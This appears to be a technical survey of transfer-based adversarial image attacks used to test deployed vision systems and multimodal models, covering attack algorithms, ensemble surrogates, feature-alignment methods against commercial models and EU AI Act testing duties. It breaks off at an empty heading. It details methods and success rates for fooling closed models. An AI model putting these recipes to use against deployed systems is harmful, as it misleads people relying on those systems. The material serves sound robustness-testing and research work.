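# Transferable adversarial attacks as vulnerability tests for deployed vision systems, and how their results are disclosed

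## Adversarial images, transfer and vulnerability assessment

An adversarial example is an input, in computer vision an image, that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model misread it, usually by a change that people hardly notice. An image that fools one model often fools others too, including models that the image's maker has never inspected. This is called transfer. It lets outsiders test products whose workings the vendor keeps secret, such as cloud services that label photographs, chatbots that accept pictures, or the cameras of driver-assistance systems. Testers make the image on a model that they can fully inspect (the surrogate model) and submit it unchanged to the product (the tested system). This is a transfer attack, whether a criminal or a security researcher carries it out.

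### One image and two conditions

The most famous adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the photograph's pixel values up or down by the same tiny amount, choosing the direction that increased the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. The change was invisible, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, but GoogLeNet classified the altered photograph as a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the pictures side by side.

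Some notation makes the idea exact. Let f be the classifier, x the clean image and y its correct label, and suppose that f gets the clean image right, so that f(x) = y. An altered image x′ is an untargeted adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

and a targeted one if

f(x′) = t, where t ≠ y, and ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here t is the target class, which the attacker picks in advance, ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the limit on that change. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives both conditions for any measure of distance. *Any Target Can be Offense* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest single change as the measure for targeted attacks.

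Sun and colleagues set ε to 16 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A pixel value of 120 can then become anything from 104 to 136, and a value of 250 anything from 234 to 255, where the scale ends. A colour image has three such values per pixel (red, green and blue), and the attacker can change all of them by the full 16 at once. This limit is roughly sixteen times the change in the panda photograph, and a change that large may well show as grain on a smooth patch of sky. Papers in this field that call their perturbations imperceptible are therefore making a claim about human eyesight, which a cap on pixel values does not prove.

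The targeted condition is much harder to meet. With 1,000 possible labels, an untargeted attack succeeds on any of 999 wrong answers and a targeted attack on exactly one. Liu and colleagues measured the difference with five classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They made untargeted examples on one classifier and showed them to the other four, which misread between 61% and 95% of them. Targeted examples fooled the surrogate every time, yet at most 4% of them produced the target class on another classifier. (When the researchers used four surrogates together, the figure for the fifth model rose to between 11% and 46%.)

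Both conditions assume that f returns one label from a known list, but deployed systems often return something else. A cloud service may return five labels with a confidence score for each, and a multimodal model (a language model that also takes images) answers in sentences. The measured success rate then depends on what the tester counts as a wrong answer.

### What the tester must know or ask

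In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to a small change in each pixel value, and use it to decide how to alter the image. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds a grey-box case, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

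Black-box attackers have two main methods. A query-based attack submits many images to the tested system and uses the results to guide the next attempt. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes such an attack on Google Cloud Vision, a ready-to-use commercial service that Google trained on its own data. A transfer attack doesn't need this feedback. The attacker develops the image entirely on the surrogate and submits only the finished image to the tested system.

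An attack can also combine the two routes. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) began with a very small set of images and asked the tested system to label them. They trained a surrogate on those labels, generated new images by shifting the old ones in directions in which the surrogate's output varied, and repeated the cycle. Then they made adversarial examples on the surrogate and submitted them to the tested system. They needed only the system's most likely label, not its confidence scores. In the companion paper *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), 800 labelled inputs were enough to attack classifiers on Amazon's and Google's platforms. This is still a transfer attack, because the adversarial examples come from a surrogate, but training that surrogate requires queries to the tested system. Comparisons of success rates should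 therefore take into account how the surrogate was trained.

A tester who lacks a model's parameters cannot compute its gradients, which rules out white-box methods. The tester can still query the model, but queries take time and money, and Papernot and colleagues note that a large number of them makes an attacker easy to detect. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) judge query-based attacks more powerful, but transfer attacks stealthier and cheaper. An honest tester has little use for stealth. The lower cost matters more, because the tester can send the same images to ten vendors without rebuilding them. Transfer can also be a more realistic test, since someone who puts a doctored sign beside a road cannot send thousands of trial images to each passing car.

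Transfer attacks can help even a tester who has full access to the model. Some defences hide the gradient without removing the model's errors, which is known as gradient masking. A white-box attack that follows the gradient may then fail even though the model is still vulnerable. The survey *Adversarial Examples* reports a case in which a defended model resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones. A surrogate model has no such defence, so adversarial examples made on it can expose the errors that gradient masking hid.

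When an adversarial image made with a surrogate model does not fool the tested system, the tester cannot tell whether the system is robust or the surrogate was a poor match for it.

### From handwritten digits to multimodal models

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which also gave the first report of transfer. The researchers altered photographs so that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled several unrelated pictures as ostriches. With handwritten digits, they found that examples made for one small network caused 20.3% errors in another, while stronger random noise caused none. Transfer also occurred between networks trained on separate sets of digits. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues attacked models on the commercial platforms of MetaMind, Amazon and Google, which misclassified 84.24%,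 96.19% and 88.94% of their examples. The platforms had trained these models for the researchers' own accounts, however, and Liu and colleagues objected that an attacker in this set-up controls the training data. They tested Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know, by sending it 400 adversarial images without first querying it to build a surrogate. Of the targeted images made with a single surrogate, 57% received labels unrelated to the picture and 2% received labels close to the target class. For targeted images made with several surrogates together, the figures were 76% and 18%. Mao and colleagues later ran a far larger study on the image services of Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google, using 180 combinations of surrogate and attack method. In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested their attack on systems that included the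 multimodal models LLaVA and Qwen-VL.

### Three aims of an assessment

A vulnerability assessment is a planned search for ways an attacker could make a system fail, and it records the conditions under which each one works. Sun and colleagues call targeted attacks "a mainstream tool for vulnerability assessment". Whether they are a good tool depends on whether the assessment is meant to find a flaw, estimate how common the flaw is, or certify that there is none, because these purposes need very different evidence.

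One successful attack is enough to show that a system has a flaw, but interpreting the result requires knowing how strongly the image was altered. Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of rose hips with "stupa" (a Buddhist shrine) as the target class, and Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple" among its top labels. They measured alterations as a root mean square over all pixel values, which averaged about 31 for the targeted images made using several surrogates. A root mean square cannot exceed the largest single change, so these images cannot all have stayed within ε = 16. The result therefore does not establish that Clarifai would have failed under that tighter limit.

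Estimating how common the flaw is requires a defined population of images, a random sample from it, and a fixed attack. The 76% figure for Clarifai does not fully meet these requirements. The researchers drew their 100 photographs at random, but only from those that all five of their own classifiers labeled correctly. They chose the target classes by hand, far in meaning from the true label, and judged Clarifai's answers subjectively. Even without these problems, 76 successes in 100 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 67% to 83%. The rate also measures only how often deliberate attacks succeed, not how often such images turn up in ordinary use, which Szegedy and colleagues said they did not deeply understand.

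Transfer attacks are good for finding flaws, but they can't certify that a model has none. That would require showing that f(x′) = f(x) for *every* x′ within the budget. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values, and ε = 16 leaves up to 33 choices for each, so the number of permitted images can run to more than 228,000 digits. Papernot and colleagues make the same point about copying a model by brute force, since M input values with K settings each give K^M possible inputs, too many to work through. A certificate must therefore rest on a proof about the model, which failed attacks don't provide. If a tester attacks 100 randomly drawn images and every attempt fails, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that this attack succeeds on fewer than about 3% of images of the same kind. A different surrogate or target class might still do much better.

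### Who asks for such tests, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Much of the demand for such tests comes from researchers. Sun and colleagues want developers to look for deficiencies before they put a neural network into a security-sensitive application, and Guo and colleagues single out biometric authentication as a field where attacks probe a system's limits. Providers also have a reason to test, because they may have to show a regulator that their system is secure. The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, in its guide *Article 15*, lists completed robustness test reports among the actions that demonstrate compliance with the European Union's AI Act.

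That article applies to high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include systems for remote biometric identification and safety components in transport or in robot-assisted surgery. The classification depends on how a system is used, so a general service for labelling photographs, the kind of product that Liu and colleagues tested, is not high-risk merely because it processes images.

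Paragraph 5 of *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack. The listed attacks include adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

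That duty is real but loosely defined. Article 15 sets no perturbation budget or tolerable success rate, and it prescribes no particular test, such as a transfer attack. Paragraph 2 leaves measurement to benchmarks whose development the Commission is to encourage. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. (2025) find shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between the legal terms and those used in machine-learning research. For example, the article places adversarial examples under cybersecurity, whereas researchers usually treat resistance to them as one of two parts of robustness, the other being resistance to accidental changes in the data.

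The duty also does not apply yet. High-risk obligations were to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety legislation already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms both dates.

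The recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cite the late preparation of technical standards among the reasons for the change. A provider that follows those standards will be presumed to conform to the requirements they cover, so in practice they may determine how much adversarial testing Article 15 requires. However, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the legislator fixed the new dates independently of the standards. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems that public authorities use. A company that starts selling a face-recognition system to private customers in November 2027, and then leaves its design unchanged, might therefore never have to meet Article 15's resilience requirement.

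## Building an attack image on a surrogate model

The tester starts with a source image x, a surrogate model F and a perturbation budget ε, and chooses a loss L, which measures how far the surrogate's output is from a reference label. In an untargeted attack, the reference is the correct label y, and the tester alters the image to increase the loss. In a targeted attack, the reference is the target class t, and the tester alters the image to decrease the loss.

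### From one step to many

The simplest method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(F(x), y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and sign reduces each component of it to +1 or −1. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to make a classifier label an image of a panda as a gibbon. The targeted version replaces y with t and subtracts the step.

Taking the sign of the gradient moves every pixel value by the same amount, however strongly it affects the loss. The budget caps each value separately, so changing one pixel less does not allow a larger change to another. If the loss were linear in the pixels, with gradient g, a change δ would raise it by the sum of all gₖδₖ, and that sum is largest when every δₖ has size ε and the sign of gₖ.

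Real losses are not straight lines, and over a distance of 16 pixel levels the direction that was right at the start may be wrong halfway. The iterative version therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

x₀ = x, xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(F(xᵢ), y)))

In each cycle the tester runs the current image through the surrogate, computes the loss and its gradient, moves every pixel value by the small amount α, and clips the result. Clipping resets any value outside the range from x − ε to x + ε, or outside the 0 to 255 scale, to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 16 and α = 2, a pixel value of 120 that always moves upward reaches 136 after eight steps and stays there. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) run 900 such steps in *S4ST*, so most of the computation goes into changing which values are at the top of their range and which are at the bottom.

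### Overfitting the surrogate

Extra attack steps keep making the image better at fooling the surrogate, but they improve it less against other models. Liang and Xiao (2023) showed this in *StyLess* using altered copies of the surrogate. They made the copies by inserting a layer that shifts the average and spread of the network's internal features, which is roughly like changing a picture's colours and textures. They kept only copies that still classified the clean image acceptably. During the attack, the original network's loss rose much faster than the copies' loss, and the gap widened as the attack went on, which suggests that the later steps were mostly exploiting peculiarities of the original network.

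Liu, Peng and colleagues measured the same effect across separate models. For each of 1,000 images, they listed the 100 images with the most similar features, once using the features of the surrogate (ResNet-50, a standard image classifier) and once using those of other classifiers. The lists overlapped by 42% on clean images and by 12% after a plain targeted attack, close to the 10% or so expected from random lists. The surrogate's lists from before and after the attack overlapped by 10%, whereas those of the other models overlapped by 32%. The attack had therefore scrambled the surrogate's features completely and those of the other models much less.

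### Momentum, random transformations and the loss

Momentum is one of the oldest remedies. The tester no longer follows the latest gradient alone but a running sum, here in the targeted form:

gᵢ₊₁ = μ · gᵢ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁, xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ − α · sign(gᵢ₊₁))

Dividing by ‖∇ₓL‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives every step the same weight. Directions that recur across steps add up, while those that keep reversing cancel out. *S4ST* uses μ = 1, so the hundredth step depends equally on all hundred gradients so far. A related addition blurs the gradient with a small filter, so that neighbouring pixels tend to change together and the pattern depends less on its exact position.

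These two are not nearly enough for a targeted attack. Using both, Liu, Peng and colleagues made images on ResNet-50 for 1,000 pairs of photograph and target class and submitted them to 14 other classifiers. On average, the classifiers assigned 0.8% of the images to their target class.

To make the attack transfer better, the tester applies a random operation T at each step, such as shrinking the image and padding the border, and computes the gradient of L(F(T(xᵢ)), t). A pattern that works only on one exact grid of pixels then stops lowering the loss, because the grid keeps changing. In the same experiment, random resizing and padding raised targeted success from 0.8% to 22.4%. Scaling over a wider range and in both directions raised it to 56.8%. The full S4ST method, which also flips the image, varies its colours and scales blocks of it separately, reached 83.0%, while the time per image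 rose only from 1.24 to 1.45 seconds.

Simple scaling reached a success rate of 58.0%, compared with 48.8% for shearing. Liu, Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to how people train vision models. Nearly every training pipeline crops and resizes its pictures at random, so most models learn to respond alike to an object at different sizes. A perturbation that survives rescaling on the surrogate therefore relies on something that other models have probably learned too. The researchers also found that geometric transformations largely duplicate one another, while colour changes have a different effect. Adding flips and colour changes to their scaling method raised success from 58.2% to 76.8%, but leaving out any one of them from the finished attack lowered success by at most about two percentage points.

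The loss itself can also hold a targeted attack back. Classifiers normally use the cross-entropy. If zⱼ is the surrogate's raw score, or logit, for class j, and pₜ the probability it assigns to the target class, then

L = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so that ∂L/∂zₜ = pₜ − 1.

The attack quickly drives pₜ towards 1 on the surrogate, and the gradient shrinks to almost zero. The update uses only the gradient's signs, so its small size doesn't matter until pₜ is within little more than a rounding error of 1, when the computed signs become largely noise. The logit loss, L = −zₜ, avoids this problem because its derivative with respect to zₜ is always −1. The attack therefore keeps raising the target's score long after the surrogate classifies the image as the target.

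Specialised losses bring only a minor improvement when measured. Liu, Peng and colleagues found that they fail when the attack uses no transformations, and their 0.8% baseline already used a modified cross-entropy designed to soften the vanishing gradient.

### Several surrogates at once

A tester can also replace the single loss with a weighted sum over M surrogates, L = Σₘ wₘLₘ. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one network lowers only that network's term, so minimizing the sum favors patterns to which all the networks respond. This method produced the gain that Liu, Chen and colleagues got from combining four classifiers in 2016. Nearly all recent attacks on multimodal models also use it, usually with three to five encoders of different sizes and training histories as surrogates.

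Most attacks set all the weights to 1, and the two recent proposals for adjusting them during the attack follow opposite rules.

### Aiming at a picture instead of a label

To attack a multimodal model, the tester picks a target image, such as a photograph of a dog, and alters the source image until a surrogate model represents the two similarly. This method, called feature alignment, is used because a multimodal model answers in free text and so has no target class whose logit the tester could raise. The surrogate is a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors. It is most often a version of CLIP, which is trained to give images and their captions similar vectors. Many multimodal models use an encoder of this kind to process images for the language model.

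The encoder divides the picture into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 has 196 of them. The encoder outputs one vector for each patch and one global vector for the whole picture. In its basic form the attack uses only the global vector. Write fₘ(x) for the global vector from encoder m and x_tar for the target image. The tester then solves

minimise Σₘ [1 − cos(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_tar))] subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

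where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, equal to 1 when they point the same way. The solution procedure is the iterative one, with small signed steps and clipping. (Other researchers train a network that outputs the perturbation directly.)

Matching whole images this way overfits badly to the surrogates. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, compared several ways of matching and found that the one with the highest similarity on the surrogates had the lowest success on commercial models. They also examined the models' descriptions of failed images from three earlier attacks. Some descriptions used vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract", because the perturbation had disturbed the models without conveying any content. These made up between 6% and 29% of the descriptions from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and between 45%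 and 76% of those from Gemini 2.0.

The only change in their own attack, M-Attack, is that at every step it cuts a random crop covering at least half of the adversarial image, enlarges it to full size, and matches its global vector to that of the target. Each large part of the image therefore has to resemble the target by itself. Successive crops overlap mostly in the middle of the image, so the target's main content builds up there, while the margins pick up more varied detail.

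In ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, most attacks failed when the adversarial image was not cropped. Cropping the target image as well made only a marginal difference. Rotation and translation, which also change what part of the image the encoder receives, worked fairly well in place of crops, but random colour changes did not. Using one encoder instead of the ensemble reduced success by 40%.

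*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which presents a second version of M-Attack, reports that random crops produce gradients nearly at right angles to each other, so two consecutive steps have almost no direction in common. The paper traces this partly to the encoders, whose gradients change sharply when the picture shifts slightly. Its method averages the gradients of several crops before taking each step, whereas momentum averages over successive steps. It also adds auxiliary images that resemble the target, so that the goal varies less.

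### From one vector to matched parts

A single global vector for the whole image can lose details of the target. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second loss term that compares patches. Its method, FOA-Attack, groups the patch vectors of each image into a few clusters and keeps only the cluster centres, uₐ for the adversarial image and v_b for the target. It then has to match centres between the two images, because their layouts differ.

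FOA-Attack treats this as an optimal transport problem, the mathematics of moving goods from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. With n clusters on each side, the cost of a pair is C_ab = 1 − cos(uₐ, v_b), and the task is to find weights π_ab ≥ 0 that

minimise Σ C_ab · π_ab, with every row and every column of π summing to 1/n.

The Sinkhorn algorithm solves a slightly smoothed version of the problem by rescaling rows and columns in turn until their sums match the required totals. The minimum cost is the local loss, and the full loss for each encoder is L_global + η · L_local, with η = 0.2.

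Suppose the source picture shows a church under a clear sky, and the target shows a dog on a sofa. The costs in this example are invented, and a lower cost means a closer resemblance. Midway through the attack, the church region has come to resemble the dog (0.2) more than the sofa (0.7), while the sky resembles neither the dog (0.8) nor the sofa (0.9). Matching each source cluster to its lowest-cost target would pair both with the dog, and nothing would pull the image towards the sofa. Transport instead assigns the church to the dog and the sky to the sofa, at a total cost of (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55, compared with 0.75 for the alternative assignment.

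FOA-Attack's ablations give weak support for patch matching. On 100 images, M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o 73% of the time and FOA-Attack 81%. Without the local term, FOA-Attack scored 76%. But the attack also retries with more clusters whenever the first attempt fails, and without that retry it scored 76% too. Against Claude 3.5, both reduced versions scored 12%, compared with 16% for the full attack. The gain attributed to patch matching may therefore come from the retry. If the tester has to read the tested system's answer to know that the first attempt failed, the retry also relies on feedback that a pure transfer attack does not use.

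The better evidence for local matching came in October 2026, from an extension called IAU-FOA that Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. It uses ten clusters throughout, with no retry, and gives the local term ten times its earlier weight. It also relaxes the transport problem. In the example, the sky has to match the sofa although the two have almost nothing in common, and such forced pairs may push the image towards accidental similarities that exist only in the surrogate. IAU-FOA replaces the fixed sums with penalties, where c_ij is the cost and P_ij the transported weight between adversarial cluster i and target cluster j:

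minimise Σ c_ij · P_ij + Σᵢ ρᵢ · d(row sum i, 1/K) + ρ · Σⱼ d(column sum j, 1/K) + a smoothing term

K is the number of clusters, and d is a divergence that equals zero when its two arguments are equal. The penalty ρᵢ depends on how good cluster i's best match is relative to the average over all clusters. The church's best similarity is 0.8 and the sky's is 0.2, with an average of 0.5, so their penalties are 1.6ρ and 0.4ρ. The method therefore penalizes the sky a quarter as much as the church for falling short of its share. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and holds them fixed while it computes the gradient, so transporting less weight overall does not lower the loss.

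IAU-FOA's second addition varies brightness and colour. At each step it makes five copies of the adversarial image, from a quarter to four times the original brightness, randomly changes the strength of the red, green and blue channels, and averages the gradients. The perturbation should not depend on one particular rendering, because a tester cannot see how a deployed system processes pictures.

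Jia, Qin and colleagues tested reduced versions on 100 image pairs against six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They counted an attack as successful when a language model scored the similarity between the descriptions of the adversarial and target images at 0.5 or higher.

| Version of IAU-FOA | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 85.5% |
| Random encoder weights | 81.7% |
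| Balanced transport (fixed sums) | 81.2% |
| Equal encoder weights | 80.0% |
| No local matching | 69.2% |
| No brightness and colour changes | 67.5% |

The two large losses, of 16 and 18 points, are unlikely to be due to chance. The others are smaller, and because every figure comes from the same 100 pairs, a difference of four or five points is weak evidence. Even the large effects depend less on the specific designs than the paper's emphasis suggests. Admix, an older technique that blends other pictures into the image, reached 81.8% when it replaced the brightness and colour changes, so most of the benefit came from having any good transformation. For local matching, the researchers compared the transport variants on three of the six models. Success was 70.3% without transport, 82.3% with balanced transport and 86.0% with adaptive transport. Relaxing the sums by the same amount for every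 cluster gave 82.0%, no better than leaving them fixed.

Colour changes help in IAU-FOA, which adds them to an attack that already includes spatial processing and local matching. They did poorly in M-Attack's ablation, but there Li and colleagues tried them in place of crops. *S4ST* also found that colour changes complemented scaling with classifiers.

A theorem accompanying the experiments compares one gradient step under balanced transport with one under uniform matching, which spreads each cluster's weight evenly over all target clusters. Transport moves the tested system closer to the target than uniform matching does if two main assumptions hold. Correct pairs must have a lower transport cost than wrong ones by some gap Δ, and the surrogate's gradient must agree with the tested system's better on correct pairs than on wrong ones. With the paper's smoothing, transport then puts at most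 0.1 · ln K / Δ of the weight on wrong pairs. For K = 10, uniform matching puts 90% of the weight on wrong pairs, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if Δ exceeds about 0.26, which is a large gap between cosines. The second assumption is also close to assuming that the attack transfers. The theorem makes the mechanism precise, but the evidence for local matching comes from the ablation.

### Encoder weights and rival designs

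The evidence for adjusting the encoder weights is the least convincing. FOA-Attack gives more weight to the encoder whose loss is falling slowest, so that an easy encoder does not dominate. IAU-FOA gives more weight to the encoder whose similarity to the target has grown fastest. These rules favor opposite kinds of encoder, yet both papers report gains over equal weights, so at least one of the two explanations must be incomplete. FOA-Attack's rule also barely changes the weights. It makes each weight proportional to exp(S), where S is the encoder's current loss divided by its previous one. If one encoder's loss falls by 5% in a step and another's stays the same, their weights differ by about 5%. The measured benefit was two images in 100 on GPT-4o and three on Claude 3.5.

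Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, object to the amount of computation that local matching by transport requires. They instead compare patches at the same position, keep the 60% that already agree best, and use the encoder's middle layers as well as its last. They start with a coarse version of the target image and add detail in stages.

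Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, keep transport but object to the clusters. A cluster centre is an average of similar patches, so they think it mostly repeats what the global vector already contains. They match the components that vary fastest from patch to patch, where they expect to find textures and edges. But they damp the fine-grained part of the gradient with respect to the pixels, because they attribute much of that part to the individual surrogate.

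A third objection, raised by Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, concerns the choice of layer. They compared the internal representations of two CLIP encoders with those of two open multimodal models and found that the last layers were not the most similar. Their O-Attack aligns several late layers with both the target image and written descriptions of it. It randomly switches off parts of the encoders during the attack and penalises solutions that work much better on some surrogates than on others. When every method used the same three encoders, O-Attack averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models, compared with 44.0% for FOA-Attack and 36.2% for M-Attack.

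O-Attack achieves strong results without matching patches by transport, and the second version of M-Attack is further evidence that this is possible. In Jia, Qin and colleagues' larger comparison, on 1,000 image pairs and six commercial models, it averaged 53.7% with global vectors alone, against 39.7% for FOA-Attack. Local matching is clearly useful inside IAU-FOA, but it isn't necessary for a strong attack. Random changes to the input and the use of several surrogates have better support, because different research groups have found large gains from them on both kinds of model.

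### Tuning on the systems under test

Liu, Peng and colleagues object that many attacks that supposedly need no access to the tested system were tuned on it, with designers trying several settings and keeping those that succeeded most often. FOA-Attack chose the weight of its local loss based on results on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. IAU-FOA chose that weight, the strength of the transport penalty and the number of clusters based on results on the same six commercial models that appear in its main comparison. Neither queried these models while making an individual image.

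The ranking of the attacks seems sound, even if the tuning inflated the scores. IAU-FOA's average fell from 85.5% on the 100 pairs to 75.0% on 1,000, but the second version of M-Attack and another recent method also lost about ten points each, so the smaller set was probably easier. In August 2026 Jia, Qin and colleagues also tested five newer commercial models that had not been used in the tuning, and IAU-FOA still led the strongest competitor by 21.5 points on average.

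*S4ST* shows that a tester can choose an attack's settings using only the surrogate. It compares settings by how well the finished images still fool the surrogate after rotation, scaling and ten other transformations. During the search, this score closely tracked the images' success against 14 other classifiers that were not used for tuning.

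## Why attacks transfer and which surrogates to test with

An image crafted on a surrogate can exploit only weaknesses that the surrogate shares with the tested system, however well the tester tunes the attack. Researchers have explained these shared weaknesses by the models' gradients, the geometry of their errors and the features they learn from data. These explanations are mostly compatible, and all are relevant to choosing a surrogate.

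### Gradients that point the same way

An example with three pixel values shows how the gradient matters. Suppose each model multiplies the values by fixed weights and adds the results to get a score, which the tester wants to raise. The gradient of the score is then the list of weights. A surrogate with weights (2, −1, 1) gives the signed step ε(1, −1, 1), which raises its own score by 4ε.

On a tested model with weights (1, −1, 0.5), the same step raises the score by ε + ε + 0.5ε = 2.5ε, the most that any permitted change can achieve. On a tested model with weights (1, 1, 0.5), the change to the second pixel value lowers the score, so the total gain is ε − ε + 0.5ε = 0.5ε, a fifth of this model's maximum of 2.5ε.

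Suppose also that each model changes its answer once its score rises by 1. An attacker who knew the weights could fool either model with ε = 0.4. The transfer attack also needs only 0.4 against the model with weights (1, −1, 0.5), but needs 2 against the other. A tester using ε = 1 would report a flaw in one model and none in the other, although both are equally easy to fool.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turn this reasoning into a general formula. They measure transfer by the loss that the finished image causes on the tested model. If the loss is nearly a straight line over the distance covered, and if the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of each pixel value, the loss rises by

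Δℓ = ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the tested model's loss, ‖∇ℓ‖ is its length, and θ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. The length limits what any attacker can achieve against this model. The cosine, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment, is the share of that maximum that an attack from this surrogate obtains. With a cap on each pixel value, the share depends on the signs of the surrogate's gradient, as in the example. The weights (2, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 0.5) are not quite parallel (their cosine is 0.95), but their signs agree and the attack loses nothing.

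Their third quantity is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss at the attacked image would change if someone retrained the surrogate on a different sample of the same kind of data. If the loss would change a lot, the attack may exploit a weakness that the surrogate has only because of its particular training sample.

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten eights and nines. They trained each surrogate on 5,900 images that the tested model had never seen, and they built a weakly and a strongly regularised version of every type of classifier. Regularisation penalises complicated solutions during training, so the model's output changes more smoothly. The strongly regularised versions had smaller gradients and resisted attack better. They also made better surrogates on average, even with a fifth of the training data. Transfer attacks came closer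 to doing as much damage as white-box attacks when the surrogate's gradient aligned better with the tested model's. Experiments with Android malware confirmed the main findings.

An outside tester can't measure how well a surrogate's gradients align with the target's, so Demontis and colleagues recommend a simple, strongly regularised surrogate as the most likely to work against an unknown system. Their evidence comes from two-class problems and neural networks with only two hidden layers. The formula behind their advice also assumes that the loss is nearly linear, which may not hold for a perturbation budget as large as ε = 16.

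### Shared directions and shared features

Two models can share many harmful directions besides that of the gradient. To count them, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, looked for perturbations at right angles to one another that each raise the loss enough to cause an error. If a perturbation must have at least a fraction α of the effect of following the gradient, there can be at most 1/α² such directions. For α = 0.2, that makes 25. (*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gives a matching construction for a cap on each pixel value.)

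On images of handwritten digits, they found an average of 44.28 directions that fooled a small fully connected network, and 24.87 of these also fooled a deeper one. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the small network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the average number of directions fell to 15.18, of which 2.24 fooled both networks.

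Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image must move before a model's prediction changes. Along the adversarial direction, one network's prediction changed at an average distance of 1.64, and a second network's changed only 0.32 away from that point. Adversarial training, or training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, widened the gap to 0.63. The perturbations had a length of 5, so they moved the image well past both points.

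These measurements describe the overlap between separately trained models but do not explain it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a reason in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. As *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) summarises it, models learn robust features, which people can perceive, and non-robust features, which people cannot perceive but which still correlate with the correct label. Adversarial examples exploit the non-robust features, so they transfer if two models have learned the same ones from similar data. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports a similar argument, that classifiers relying on the same weak features misclassify the same altered images.

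Two earlier experiments by Tramèr and colleagues fit this explanation well. In one, they made perturbations without any surrogate. They took the difference between the average handwritten three and the average seven, and shifted every image along it towards the wrong digit. This pattern in the data was enough to reduce the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%.

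In the other experiment, they added a feature that only one type of model could use. They gave two central pixels values with the same sign in every image of a 7 and opposite signs in every image of a 3. The product of the two values then identifies the digit perfectly, but only a quadratic model can compute it; a linear model cannot. Before this change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the linear and the quadratic model. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbation that fooled one did not work on the other.

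### Ordinary and robust surrogates

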